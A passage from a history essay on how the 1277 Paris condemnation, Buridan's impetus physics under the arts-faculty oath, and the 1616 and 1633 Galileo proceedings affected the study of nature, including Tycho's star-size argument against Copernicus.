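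Their actual claims were more careful. Boethius argued that philosophers could not prove that the world had a beginning, although as a Christian he believed that it had one. Similarly, a judge might acquit a defendant on the evidence the court may hear while knowing from other evidence that he is guilty, even though there is only one truth about what he did.

Tempier still had some reason to be suspicious. The historian Edward Grant, whom Carroll quotes, observes that arts masters often left Aristotle's arguments standing and rejected only the conclusions, on grounds of faith. A student could easily decide that Aristotle had won. One condemned article was that nobody could refute Aristotle's arguments for an eternal world without attributing a contradiction to God's will. Another was that philosophers ought to debate and settle every question that can be debated using reason. These two prohibitions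 are the clearest evidence that the ban restricted inquiry. A scholar may believe a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it, and under Tempier's rules it was dangerous to admit this.

### What happened to the scholars

Peter of Auvergne, a Paris master, wrote two sets of questions on Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, one before the 1277 ban and one after. In the second he changed his views on whether the world is eternal, whether the heavens are alive, and whether an infinite number of things can exist. He may have had other reasons, but the change is hard to explain without the ban. It is the best-documented case of a scholar altering what he taught about nature.

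The evidence about Siger and Boethius is weaker. Siger never returned to teaching, and Boethius disappears from the academic record. But Siger was already living in Liège when the inquisitor summoned him, so the list of 1277 cannot have driven him out of Paris. Later in March 1277, an inquiry linked to Tempier also condemned 51 propositions from the work of the theologian Giles of Rome. Giles later complained that some of the 219 articles owed more to the "obstinacy of a few" than to the masters' advice.

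Students who became bachelors of theology had to swear not to support any article that Rome or Paris had condemned. Scholars quoted the bishop's list, known as the "Parisian articles", throughout the fourteenth century, though not always respectfully. Michon (2013), in *Les condamnations de 1277 et la naissance de la science moderne*, reports that John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught in both England and Paris, argued that the articles did not cross the sea. Others joked that they did not even cross the bridges. In the late 1290s Godfrey of Fontaines, a Paris theologian, publicly concluded that the bishop should at least suspend the articles that seemed to concern Aquinas.

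After the pope made Aquinas a saint, the clergy of Notre-Dame complained that the list now insulted both him and the Church. *Der Widerruf der «Articuli Parisienses» (1277) im Jahr 1325*, by the historian Anneliese Maier, describes how a later bishop, Stephen de Bourret, had the articles examined. On 14 February 1325 he annulled the condemnation so far as it touched, or was said to touch, Aquinas's teaching. The rest of the ban remained in force. He acted to protect a saint's reputation, not the freedom to study nature. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the decree, and another bishop had to repeat it in 1336. Maier points out that Jean Buridan, by then a celebrated arts master, still treated two of the articles connected with Aquinas as condemned.

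### The two articles that interested Duhem

So far, the ban looks harmful, though the harm was limited. The argument that it also helped science depends mainly on two articles about God's power. As translated in SUNY Geneseo's *The Condemnation of 1277 (Examples)*, one is that the first cause, meaning God, "could not make several worlds". The other is that God "could not move the Heavens with a rectilinear motion" because this would leave a vacuum. The bishop condemned both claims as errors, so a master now had to allow that God could do these things, but not that God had done them.

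Aristotle thought both impossible. By a "world" he meant the whole system of the Earth at the centre with the heavens turning around it. He held that all earthy matter naturally moves towards the centre. If there were two worlds, earth in the second would have to move towards our centre, and so away from its own, which would make it heavy and light at once. A second world also seemed to require empty space between the two, which he thought impossible.

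The second article raised the same difficulty more sharply. Aristotle defined a thing's place as the inner surface of whatever surrounds it, such as the inside of a jug that holds water. In his view, nothing surrounded the outermost heaven, so it had no place to move to. To move the whole world sideways, God would need an empty space to move it into, and would leave another behind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* describes Duhem (1861–1916) as a physicist who tried to derive all of physics and chemistry from thermodynamics, and also as an important philosopher of science. In 1904, while looking for material on the history of mechanics, he came across many medieval manuscripts on physics that historians had neglected. By 1909 he was writing that if he had to date the birth of modern science, he would choose 1277.

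Duhem argued that theology, rather than a better physics drawn from experience, first defeated Aristotle. In his view, Aristotle's physics was a connected system, supported in part by the impossibility of a vacuum, the definition of place and the single central Earth. Tempier declared that Christians could not accept these as limits on what God could do, and so unintentionally required a new physics that Christians could accept. He held that the Paris masters of the fourteenth century built one and that their work reached Galileo through Italy.

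In the eighth volume of *Le Système du Monde* (1958), published long after his death, Duhem argued that the article on several worlds forced scholars to start the whole theory of the infinite again. Aristotle had denied that anything could be infinitely large, or even grow without limit, but if God could always add another world, there was no greatest possible size.

Later scholars used these articles. John of Ripa, writing in about 1344, relied on the one about moving the heavens to argue that the world sits in a void. Nicole Oresme, the bishop who discussed whether the Earth might move, went further than the bishop of Paris required. He gave physical arguments for the possibility of several worlds, and reasoned that "up" and "down" have meaning only relative to a particular centre, so each world could have its own. Michon adds the less obvious case of some articles that defended God's power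 to preserve a quality without the thing it belongs to. Theologians needed this power to explain how the taste and colour of bread survive in the Eucharist when the bread does not. If that is possible, then length, breadth and depth can perhaps exist without a body, which comes close to describing empty space.

### Why historians no longer accept Duhem's date

Duhem wrote that a Parisian, a Frenchman and a Christian should each be proud of this history. Powrie (2010), in *Duhem, Pierre*, thinks Duhem's beliefs shaped his account of 1277, and they probably did. But his motives do not determine whether he was right, and he did not always take the position one would expect of a Catholic. He praised Aquinas's critics while the Catholic Church was promoting Aquinas as its model philosopher.

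Alexandre Koyré, a leading historian of the seventeenth-century Scientific Revolution, objected that Tempier's document was too full of errors and misconceptions to mark the birth of science. That objection is weak by itself, since a muddled document can have useful results. Critics who followed Koyré argued more convincingly that Galileo's methods were new. Medieval scholars applied mathematics to imaginary cases and, outside astronomy, seldom to real movements. Galileo used ideal cases, such as a body falling in a vacuum, to explain how real bodies fall, and he treated experience as a test of the explanation.

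John Murdoch, a historian of medieval science, found a gap in Duhem's evidence. Duhem thought the most important achievements of the fourteenth century were its new ideas about thrown and falling bodies, including Buridan's impetus. But none of the 219 articles dealt with either subject. Murdoch noted that Duhem could connect many other developments with the ban, "often with some straining", but could connect these two only in the most general way. The ban may still have made scholars more willing to question Aristotle about everything, though that claim is too vague to test and much weaker than Duhem's.

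Scholars also distinguished between what God could do and what exists. Albert of Saxony, another fourteenth-century Paris master, remarked that God could create a stone outside the world even though there is no space there now. A scholar could grant everything Tempier demanded and still believe that the actual world was just as Aristotle had described it, and most did. Universities increasingly required the study of Aristotle during the fourteenth century, when Duhem thought Aristotle's influence was ebbing.

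Some historians reverse Duhem's argument. Luca Bianchi sees the arts masters as the innovators of the 1270s because they wanted to pursue natural philosophy by its own arguments. He thinks Tempier was trying to stop them. Carroll argues that stressing God's unlimited power discouraged people from looking for causes in nature, and he cites William of Ockham's conclusion that nobody can be certain of a necessary connection between cause and effect. Pope Urban VIII later made a similar appeal to God's power against Galileo, arguing that God could produce the tides by means unknown to us. The articles on philosophy support Bianchi's point well. Carroll's is harder to accept in full, since he grants that questioning Aristotle in this way led to fruitful new work.

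### Grant's more modest claim

Grant kept the part of Duhem's thesis that the evidence supports. In *The effect of the condemnation of 1277* (1982), he wrote that the most important result of the ban was a new emphasis on God's power to do anything short of a logical contradiction. The doctrine was old, but after 1277 scholars often brought it into discussions of Aristotle's physics. They got used to asking what would happen if God made a vacuum or a second world, and sometimes found that Aristotle had poor reasons for calling these things impossible. Grant did not think this produced modern science.

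One objection to Grant is that people had asked such questions before. Ancient writers had imagined going to the edge of the universe, and Aquinas had used God's power to argue that an eternal world was possible, though he believed that the world had a beginning. Michon answers that the fourteenth-century scholars differed mainly in what they counted as a contradiction. Many earlier thinkers agreed that God could do anything except the contradictory, but they counted empty space and qualities without a subject as contradictions. Their successors no longer did, and they appealed to God's power much more often when they discussed nature.

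According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no specialist now believes that modern science began in 1277, and among recent historians, Grant's position is probably the closest to Duhem's. The encyclopedia also says that the ban clearly affected scholars at the university, and gives Peter of Auvergne as an example.

This evidence counts against White's rule without establishing Duhem's thesis. White's rule requires the ban to have gravely harmed science, but historians can point to only one scholar who changed his views on nature and a few kinds of argument that became risky, and physics was flourishing in Paris two generations later. Duhem's thesis requires the ban to have caused that flourishing. Michon suggests imagining the same history without Tempier's decree, but with the theologians of the time still arguing that God could make other worlds. He thinks the account of how seventeenth-century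 physics arose would lose very little. He is much less sure that Galileo could have done his work if fourteenth-century physics had disappeared as well.

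## How freely could Jean Buridan work under these rules?

Much of the fourteenth-century physics that Galileo may have needed came from Jean Buridan, an arts master who taught in Paris from the 1320s until about 1358. He spent his whole career under Tempier's list and the arts faculty's statute of 1272. Many of his lectures survive, and they show in some detail what a master could teach about nature under these rules.

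Buridan came from Béthune in northern France and began as a student on a stipend for the needy. He served twice as rector, the head of the university, in 1328 and 1340. Ambitious masters usually moved on to theology, law or medicine, but he apparently never did, and nobody knows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan* rules out poverty as the reason, because a document of 1349 lists him among the masters who could support themselves, and suggests that he preferred the arts faculty. Staying there meant he could not write theology, the form in which most philosophers of his time published their ideas. But he belonged to no religious order, so he did not have to defend Aquinas, as a Dominican would have, or Duns Scotus, as a Franciscan would have.

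Buridan taught largely through "questions", in which a master took a claim from Aristotle, asked whether it was true, set out arguments on both sides and gave his own answer.

### Why a thrown stone keeps moving

Aristotle thought a stone falls by nature but moves upwards or sideways only while something in contact with it pushes it. Once the stone has left the thrower's hand, only the air touches it, so he concluded that the air keeps it going. In his lectures on the *Physics*, which appear in English as *John Buridan and the Theory of Impetus*, Buridan found two versions of this idea. In the first, air rushes into the space behind the stone to prevent a vacuum and pushes the stone forward. In the second, which Aristotle seemed to prefer, the hand moves the nearby air together with the stone, and each portion of air then pushes the next.

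Buridan thought neither version worked, and he argued from ordinary experience. A smith's wheel keeps spinning after the smith lets go, but it stays in place, so there is no space behind it for air to fill. It would keep turning even if someone cut off the surrounding air with a cloth. A lance with a point at both ends flies as fast as one with a blunt back, although air can hardly push against a point. When men stop hauling a ship upstream, it keeps moving for a long time, and a sailor on deck feels the air only from the front. If the ship carried straw, the stalks would bend backwards. And if air kept thrown objects moving, people could throw a feather farther than a stone.

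It isn't clear whether Buridan ever tried the cloth or the lance. In the encyclopedia article *Buridan, Jean*, Ernest Moody describes him as neither an experimenter nor a mathematical physicist, though on his way to the papal court at Avignon he once climbed Mont Ventoux to observe the weather.

Buridan argued that the thrower gives the stone itself a quality he called impetus, which keeps it moving in the direction of the throw until air resistance and the stone's weight overcome it. A faster throw gives a stronger impetus. A body with more matter can also take in more impetus, which is why a piece of iron goes farther than a piece of wood of the same size.

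Buridan gave no units, but the explanation can be illustrated with invented ones. Suppose impetus equals matter multiplied by speed. Someone throws a piece of iron with 10 units of matter and a piece of wood with 1 unit, the same size and shape, both at a speed of 5. The iron has an impetus of 50 and the wood an impetus of 5. If the air then removes 1 unit of impetus from each, the iron has 49 left and loses a fiftieth of its speed, slowing to 4.9, while the wood has 4 left and loses a fifth, slowing to 4.

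Buridan explained falling bodies in a similar way. At first only a stone's weight moves it downwards, but as it moves it gains impetus, which then acts together with the weight. The stone therefore goes faster and gains more impetus, so it speeds up all the way down. He also used impetus to explain why jumpers take a run-up and why a bell keeps swinging after the ringer stops.

### How impetus differs from momentum and inertia

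Matter multiplied by speed is almost the modern definition of momentum, and Moody thinks Buridan meant an equivalent quantity. But momentum measures a body's motion, whereas Buridan thought impetus caused it. He argued that impetus could not be the motion itself, because nothing can produce itself, and he compared it to the quality that a magnet puts into iron. He still believed, as Aristotle did, that a moving body needs something to move it, and had merely relocated the mover from the air to the stone.

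Newton's principle of inertia has no such requirement. A body travelling steadily in a straight line needs no cause to keep going, only a cause to speed up, slow down or turn. Buridan came close to this when he wrote that impetus would last forever if nothing opposed it. Francis of Marchia, a Franciscan who taught in Paris around 1322, had already proposed a similar force, but he thought it faded by itself.

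Other parts of Buridan's physics were further from Newton's. He thought that impetus could carry a wheel round in a circle as naturally as it carried a stone in a line, whereas in Newton's physics a force must constantly pull each part of the rim inwards. He also accepted that a body would fall instantaneously if nothing resisted it, which is hard to reconcile with a stone that gains speed gradually. He revised parts of Aristotle's physics but kept most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects Duhem's description of him as a forerunner of Galileo.

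### An impetus for the heavens

Aristotle held that immaterial intelligences turned the heavenly spheres, and medieval Christians often identified these with angels. Buridan observed that the Bible mentions no such movers. He suggested that God might have given each sphere an impetus when he created the world. Nothing in the heavens would resist this motion, and the spheres had no tendency to move in any other way, so the impetus would never weaken. God would not need to push them again, beyond the general support he gives to everything that happens. Buridan added that God could therefore rest on the seventh day.

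This was a bold suggestion, because it explained the motion of the heavens by the same quality that explained the motion of a thrown stone, and Aristotle had kept the two apart. Buridan wrote that he was not asserting it and wished to learn from the masters of theology how these things happen. He may have been protecting himself, or he may have sincerely thought that creation was a subject for theologians. Either way, his students heard the whole argument. Elsewhere he remarked that there might be "great legions of angels" beyond the number of the spheres, but nobody could prove it from what we perceive.

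Nicole Oresme, who probably studied with Buridan and later became a theologian, still held that intelligences moved the heavens. His reasons seem to have come from physics. According to *Nicole Oresme* (2008), he appears to have thought that impetus used itself up and that it accompanied accelerating motion, whereas the heavens turn at a steady rate.

### Does the Earth turn?

Buridan also asked whether the heavens circle the Earth each day or the Earth turns on its axis. He reported that many people thought the second view probable, and he granted that the sky would look the same either way. *Nicole Oresme and moving earth* (2010) describes his comparison with a boat travelling along a coast, from which an observer sees only that the boat and shore are moving relative to each other. He also argued from simplicity that it seems more reasonable for the small Earth to turn than for the vast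 outermost heaven to circle it at enormous speed.

Buridan decided against the Earth's rotation because an arrow shot straight up comes down in the same place. If the Earth turned, he reasoned, the ground would move east during the flight and the arrow would land to the west. At the latitude of Paris, the ground would be moving at about 300 metres a second, so an arrow that spent five seconds in the air would land a kilometre and a half away.

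Buridan considered the reply that the air carries the arrow along, but he thought the arrow's upward impetus would partly resist the air's sideways push. His own theory offered a better reply. On a turning Earth, the archer, the bow and the arrow would be moving east before the shot, so the arrow would already have an eastward impetus. Moody suggests that Buridan may have anticipated an objection that Albert of Saxony made later, that the arrow has a wider circle to cover high above the ground, so its eastward impetus would not carry it far enough. This effect is real but amounts to only about a centimetre for a five-second flight.

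Oresme answered the arrow argument in about 1377, in a French commentary on Aristotle that he wrote for King Charles V. In the passage that appears in *Laws of motion before Newton*, he suggests that the arrow moves east with the air and everything else near the ground. He imagines a man on a fast ship who does not notice that it is moving. If the man draws his hand down along the mast, the hand seems to him to move straight down, although the ship is also carrying it forward. On a turning Earth, an arrow would seem to go straight up and down for the same reason.

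Oresme concluded that nobody could prove by experience or argument that the heavens turn rather than the Earth. He still believed that the heavens turn, which Moody attributes to the Bible, because it seemed to assume a motionless Earth. So Buridan, the arts master, rejected the Earth's rotation for a mistaken physical reason, and Oresme, the theologian, rejected it for a scriptural one even though he had found Buridan's mistake. The discussion did Oresme no harm, and he became bishop of Lisieux in 1377, partly as a reward for translating and commenting on Aristotle.

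Scholars in Paris had considerable freedom because they could propose very unorthodox ideas in writing while denying any commitment to them. Those denials also make it impossible to tell whether any of them privately thought that the Earth turned. They could certainly teach that it moved a little. Buridan argued that as rain and rivers wash soil into the sea, the Earth's centre of gravity shifts, and the whole Earth must move slightly to bring that point back to the centre of the universe.

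### The oath and the vacuum

The 1272 statute, which barred arts masters from pure theology and from deciding any question against the faith, bound their successors too. Each new rector had to swear to make every bachelor about to become a master take the same oath. If the faculty still followed this procedure, Buridan took the oath in the 1320s and later heard others take it as rector.

Buridan's oath caused him trouble when he lectured on whether a vacuum is possible. Aristotle had said it was not, but since 1277 masters had been required to accept that God could make one. Buridan therefore discussed God's power, and many theologians reproached him for mixing their subject with physics. The UC Davis collection includes Ludovicus Coronel's account of Buridan's reply. Coronel, who wrote on Aristotle's *Physics* between 1506 and 1511, reports that Buridan answered humbly that he would rather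 not be bound in this way. But he had sworn to decide for the faith whenever a question touched it, and this one clearly did, so he had to explain what theology taught about the vacuum or break his oath.

Buridan's answer was clever because it used one half of the oath to counter the other. It also shows that the rules extended well into physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Buridan* quotes the historian Hans Thijssen, who argues that medieval scholars saw censure as an exercise of teaching authority rather than a restraint on academic freedom. That may be true of most of them, but Buridan's reply suggests that he felt restrained.

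Coronel also saw that a loyal master might meet an argument against the faith that he could not refute, and so be unable to keep his oath. He proposed that the master not present such an argument to his students, which would have kept the hardest arguments out of the classroom. He noticed too that if two Catholic masters disagreed on a question touching the faith, such as whether anything can be infinite, one of them would have to be a perjurer. The oath had lapsed by the time Coronel wrote. He could not remember taking it, and he regretted its disappearance.

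Buridan's more general solution was to claim less certainty for physics. Many earlier commentators had treated its principles as necessary truths, which seemed to limit God's power. Buridan held that we accept these principles because we have seen them hold in many cases and fail in none. They are certain only if we assume what he called the "common course of nature". He could therefore admit that God might work a miracle at any moment and still study what normally happens. Nicholas of Autrecourt, another Paris scholar, had used God's power to argue that we can never be certain what causes what. Buridan replied that physics does not need that kind of certainty. Carroll worries that stressing God's power discouraged people from looking for causes, but Buridan's example shows that someone could fully accept God's power and still look for them.

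Buridan ranked theology first, but he bluntly refused to call it *scientia*, because it starts from articles of faith that people believe without evidence. *The Philosopher as Arts Master*, a recent study of his career, calls this a remarkable thing to say after 1277. Yet he escaped the charges that other scholars faced. In 1347 the chancellor and the theology faculty condemned teachings of Jean de Mirecourt, a theologian whose philosophy, in Moody's view, was very similar to Buridan's. Moody attributes Buridan's escape to his tact, and above all to his habit of using these ideas as a method for studying nature rather than as claims about ultimate reality. Buridan had also helped to enforce the limits. As rector in 1340, he signed a statute against masters who interpreted texts too literally, and one of its articles was directed at a statement of Autrecourt's.

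The 1277 list seems to have affected Buridan's ethics too, or at least how he worded it. Tempier had condemned the view that the will cannot act against reason. Buridan wrote that the will is free to put off a choice when the best option is uncertain, which sounds like agreement with Tempier. But he also held that the will can delay only if reason judges delay to be good, so the will still follows reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have borrowed his opponents' terms to avoid suspicion. "Buridan's ass", the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay, appears nowhere in his surviving works, and critics probably invented it to mock this theory.

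So Buridan could present almost any idea about nature to his students and argue for it at length. But he could not conclude against the faith, and on some questions he knew before he started which answer he had to reach. These limits did no visible damage to his work on thrown and falling bodies, though we have no record of anything he decided not to write.

### What happened to his books

Students and followers took copies of Buridan's lectures across Europe, and masters at newer universities, including Prague and Vienna, used them to teach Aristotle. *The Ockamist or Terminist School* mentions that the Czech scholar Jerome of Prague got into trouble at Heidelberg in 1406 for attacking Buridan and other nominalists. A Cologne document of 1425 calls the previous hundred years "the age of Buridan". His physics was still required reading at Cracow when Copernicus studied there.

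The ban on Buridan's books came more than a century after his death, when King Louis XI of France ordered the confiscation of all nominalist books on 1 March 1474. (Some histories say 1473, because the French year then began at Easter.) The dispute was mainly about logic and language. In a letter to the king, which The Logic Museum's *Nominalism* reproduces, some of the Paris masters explained that nominalists do not assume a separate thing for every word. For example, nominalists would say that God and God's wisdom are the same, while their opponents, the realists, distinguished them. Both sides were mostly clerics, and neither was defending science against religion.

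Louis withdrew the order in 1481, and interest in Buridan revived. In 1516 George Lockert, one of Buridan's editors, wrote that Buridan still ruled the study of physics in Paris. Some popular accounts have since misdescribed the king's order as a Church ban. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Jean Buridan*, followers of Ockham had Buridan's works placed on the Index from 1474 to 1481. But the Index did not yet exist, and Louis was confiscating the books of Ockham's followers.

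## Why was Galileo condemned, and what did the evidence show at the time?

The Church's highest authorities condemned Galileo, whereas a king had banned Buridan's books. Two popes and the cardinals of the Roman Inquisition dealt with Galileo between 1615 and 1633, and many of their documents survive. They condemned the idea that the Earth moves because they thought it contradicted the Bible. Many astronomers also doubted that the Earth moves, for respectable scientific reasons.

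Nicolaus Copernicus argued in *On the Revolutions* (1543) that the Earth turns daily and circles the Sun yearly. Galileo Galilei (1564–1642) became famous in 1610 for his discoveries with the telescope, and the Medici, who ruled Tuscany, made him their court mathematician and philosopher.

### The letters on Scripture

In December 1613 Christina of Lorraine, mother of the Grand Duke of Tuscany, asked Galileo's former student Benedetto Castelli how the Earth could move when the Bible seemed to rule it out. In a review of Mario Livio's book *Galileo and the Science Deniers*, Christopher Graney (2020), a historian of astronomy at the Vatican Observatory, points out that neither she nor Cosimo Boscaglia, the professor who took her side, disputed anything Galileo had seen. Graney concludes that they were not denying science.

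Galileo replied in a letter to Castelli, which he expanded in 1615 into a long letter to Christina. He argued that Scripture and nature both come from God and cannot contradict each other, but that Scripture often uses the language of ordinary people. He concluded that theologians should not use Scripture to settle questions about nature that observation and proof can answer.

Theologians had already reconciled scripture with astronomy in the case of the Moon. Genesis calls the Sun and Moon the "two great lights", yet the ancient astronomer Ptolemy had calculated that the Moon was much smaller than any visible star. Graney (2023), in *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?*, shows that Thomas Aquinas and John Calvin both accepted the astronomers' result and explained that Genesis describes how the lights look from the Earth.

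In February 1615 a Dominican friar, Niccolò Lorini, sent the Inquisition a copy of Galileo's letter to Castelli. According to Motta's *Nature, Faith, and the Judge of Faith*, Lorini complained that "Galileists" in Florence wanted Scripture to come last in questions of natural philosophy and that they said its interpreters often made mistakes. He objected to laymen interpreting the Bible as well as to their astronomy. Galileo sent a friend in Rome a milder version, which he passed off as the original, and suggested that a copyist might have changed some words in Lorini's. The original, found in 2018 with Galileo's own alterations on it, shows that Lorini's copy was accurate.

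Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a Jesuit and one of the Church's leading theologians, explained his position that April to Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a friar who had published a defence of Copernicus. INTERS's *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo's Claim in favor of Heliocentrism* gives the full text. Bellarmine saw no danger in supposing that the Earth moves to calculate what we see in the sky, but he called it "a very dangerous thing" to say that it really moves. The Council of Trent, which met between 1545 and 1563 to answer the Reformation, had forbidden Catholics to interpret Scripture against the common opinion of the Church Fathers. According to Bellarmine, the Fathers all held that the Sun circles a motionless Earth.

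The Council's rule covered matters of faith and morals, so Foscarini could reply that astronomy was neither. Bellarmine answered that everything in Scripture is a matter of faith because of who said it. He said it was as heretical to deny that Jacob had twelve sons as to deny the virgin birth. But he allowed that if someone demonstrated that the Earth circles the Sun, theologians would have to admit that they had misunderstood Scripture. He doubted that anyone could, and until someone did, the Fathers' reading would stand.

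### The decisions of 1616

In January 1616 Francesco Ingoli, a cleric who later helped to censor Copernicus's book, sent Galileo an essay against the moving Earth. Ingoli gave eighteen mathematical and physical arguments and four theological ones, and invited Galileo to concentrate on the scientific ones. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) traces much of the essay to the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. Maurice Finocchiaro, a philosopher who has translated many of the trial documents, thinks the Inquisition probably commissioned the essay and relied on it.

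On 24 February 1616, eleven theologians gave the Inquisition their opinion, which appears in Finocchiaro's translation in SHiPS Education's *Galileo Trial || 1616 Documents*. They called the claim that the Sun is motionless at the centre of the world "foolish and absurd in philosophy", meaning natural philosophy, and formally heretical. They considered the claim that the Earth moves equally absurd in philosophy and "at least erroneous in faith", which was less serious than heresy.

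In the original, a semicolon separates the judgement about philosophy from the one about heresy. In *The Inquisition followed sound science*, Haqq-Misra takes this as a sign that the theologians had separate scientific objections. That is plausible, especially after Ingoli's essay, but they gave no scientific reasons. They gave a reason only for the charge of heresy, which was that the idea contradicted Scripture.

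This opinion stayed secret for years. *The Inquisition's Semicolon* (2014) explains that a paraphrase became public only when the Inquisition sent copies of Galileo's 1633 sentence around Europe. The Congregation of the Index, the committee of cardinals in charge of banned books, issued the public decree on 5 March 1616. The cardinals called the doctrine false and "altogether contrary to the Holy Scripture", but not heretical. They banned Foscarini's book outright, suspended Copernicus's until it was corrected, and prohibited all other books that taught the same doctrine. They did not name any work by Galileo.

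What officials told Galileo himself is harder to establish. Pope Paul V had ordered Bellarmine to warn him to abandon the opinion. If Galileo refused, the commissary, who ran the Inquisition's cases, was to forbid him even to discuss it. According to the Inquisition's record of 26 February, Bellarmine gave the warning and the commissary immediately issued an injunction forbidding Galileo to hold, teach or defend the opinion "in any way whatever". The record includes no refusal, and Galileo did not sign it.

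In May, after rumours spread that Galileo had renounced his views and done penance, Bellarmine gave him a certificate denying them. He wrote only that Galileo had been told that nobody could hold or defend the doctrine. Galileo could reasonably think that this left him free to discuss it as a hypothesis. Some historians have suspected that the injunction was forged later, but according to Kelly's *Galileo's Non-Trial (1616), Pre-Trial (1632–1633), and Trial (May 10, 1633)* (2017), most scholars now reject this idea.

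### The *Dialogue* and the trial

In 1623 an admirer of Galileo became Pope Urban VIII. He allowed Galileo to write about the Copernican system as a hypothesis, and Galileo published his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* in 1632, after Church censors had licensed it. In the book, Salviati argues for Copernicus against Simplicio, who defends Aristotle and usually loses. Urban had wanted the book to include his own argument about God's power and the tides, and Galileo gave that argument to Simplicio.

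Urban stopped the sale of the book and appointed a commission to examine it. When the Tuscan ambassador asked him to tell Galileo the objections in advance, he replied angrily that the Inquisition never did such things. At the first interrogation, on 12 April 1633, officials therefore asked Galileo whether he could guess why he was there. Kelly argues that withholding the charge was routine for the Inquisition but broke Church law, which since 1215 had required a judge to tell a suspect the charge before questioning him.

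Galileo denied that he had defended Copernicus in the *Dialogue*, a denial that hardly any reader of the book could have believed. On 27 April the commissary visited him privately and persuaded him to admit that he had gone too far, in return for a lighter punishment. Three days later Galileo confessed that a reader who did not know his intentions might think he supported the false side. He offered to extend the book to refute that side properly. The formal trial, on 10 May, probably lasted about an hour.

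On 16 June Urban ordered officials to question Galileo about his beliefs under threat of torture. Galileo told them that he had considered both systems possible before 1616 and had believed only Ptolemy's since. This is very hard to accept, given what he had written in the *Dialogue*.

The cardinals sentenced Galileo on 22 June, and seven of the ten signed the sentence. In the text that Famous Trials reproduces, they found him "vehemently suspected of heresy", a lesser offence than heresy itself. They suspected him of believing that the Earth moves and that someone may defend an opinion as probable after the Church has declared it contrary to Scripture. Kelly stresses that they did not convict him of breaking the injunction, though they described it at length. They banned the *Dialogue*, sentenced him to prison for as long as they pleased, and told him to recite seven psalms every week for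 three years.

Galileo, aged about seventy, then read out an abjuration, a formal renunciation of these beliefs. Museo Galileo's *The abjuration (1633)* gives its opening, in which he describes himself kneeling before the cardinals. A second conviction would have made him a relapsed heretic, which carried the death penalty.

The Inquisition soon changed his sentence to house arrest. He stayed first with the archbishop of Siena and then at his own villa near Florence, where he lived until his death in 1642. The Inquisition also forbade publication of anything he had written or might write, so his book on mechanics, *Two New Sciences*, was published in Holland in 1638.

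Popular accounts of Galileo's trial often add a dungeon, torture, a burning and a defiant remark. Galileo spent at most one night in the Inquisition's prison. Officials threatened him with torture but did not use it, perhaps because their rules exempted old or frail prisoners. The authorities burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1600, but they did not burn Galileo. In September 2025, a front-page *New York Times* article connected Bruno's death with Copernicus, but Graney replied on the Vatican Observatory website that no historian believes this. Bruno had denied the divinity of Christ, among other heresies. Galileo's supposed remark about the Earth, "and yet it moves", first appears in writing more than a century after his death.

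### The evidence in 1616

By 1616 Galileo's telescopic observations had refuted Ptolemy's system. In that system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun's path, so we should never see it almost fully lit. Galileo saw it pass through a full set of phases, like the Moon's. It looked small when nearly full and large when a thin crescent, as it would if it circled the Sun. Jesuit astronomers in Rome had confirmed his discoveries by 1611, though a few philosophers refused to look through the telescope.

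Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus did not prove that the Earth moves. Tycho Brahe (1546–1601) had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. In this arrangement, called the Tychonic system, the Sun, Moon and planets appear exactly as they would in Copernicus's system, so it predicted the same phases of Venus. Galileo had also discovered four moons of Jupiter, which showed that not everything circles the Earth, but Tycho's followers already agreed with that.

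Physics seemed to favour Tycho. Nobody could explain what kept the heavy Earth moving, whereas most people believed the heavens were made of something lighter that naturally moved in circles. On the other hand, if the Earth stood still, the stars had to circle it every day, at about 6,700 kilometres a second on Tycho's own figures for their distance.

If the Earth moved around the Sun, as Copernicus claimed, the stars should have shown a yearly parallax, but nobody could find any. Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for anyone to notice it. Tycho objected that stars so distant would have to be enormous to look as large as they did.

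### How large would the stars have to be?

Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, sets out Tycho's argument. To the naked eye, stars look like small discs. Tycho measured the brightest as about two arcminutes wide and a star of medium brightness as about one. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the Moon is about thirty arcminutes wide. Tycho detected no parallax, the yearly shift in a star's apparent position that the Earth's motion would cause. His instruments were accurate to about an arcminute, so any parallax had to be smaller than that.

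Suppose a star's parallax is one arcminute, measured from one side of the Earth's orbit to the other. An object that looks one arcminute wide is about 3,438 times as far away as it is wide. The Earth's orbit is 2 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so the star is about 2 × 3,438 = 6,876 units away.

If the star also looks one arcminute wide, its real width is 6,876 ÷ 3,438 = 2 units, the same as the width of the Earth's orbit. Tycho measured the Sun as 31 arcminutes wide, so it is 31 ÷ 3,438 = 0.009 units across. The star is therefore about 222 times as wide as the Sun. A smaller parallax would make the star further away and larger.

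The table applies the same calculation to Tycho's measurements. For a motionless Earth, he placed the stars just beyond Saturn, at about 12.5 units.

| Star | Apparent width | Width if the Earth is still | Width if the Earth moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest (first magnitude) | 120 arcseconds | 0.8 Suns | at least 440 Suns |
| Middling (third magnitude) | 65 arcseconds | 0.4 Suns | at least 240 Suns |
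| Barely visible (sixth magnitude) | 20 arcseconds | 0.1 Suns | at least 74 Suns |

If the Earth stood still, the stars were a little smaller than the Sun, but if it moved, even the faintest star had to be enormous. The German Copernican Christoph Rothmann accepted this and asked Tycho what was absurd about it, since a greater king deserves a larger palace. The Dutch Copernican Philips Lansbergen made a similar argument in 1629. The Copernicans in this dispute were appealing to God's greatness to answer opponents who relied on measurements.

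In 1624 Galileo replied to Ingoli that stars look much smaller through a telescope. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* explains that this did not solve the problem of their size, because a telescope should also reveal a smaller parallax. Nobody saw one, so the stars had to be further away, and therefore large again. This objection depended on how carefully astronomers had searched for parallax, and Galileo complained that nobody had searched properly. In the *Dialogue* he calculated that a faint star as big as the Sun would be 2,160 times as far away as the Sun. But at that distance its parallax would be about three arcminutes, which Tycho's instruments could have detected.

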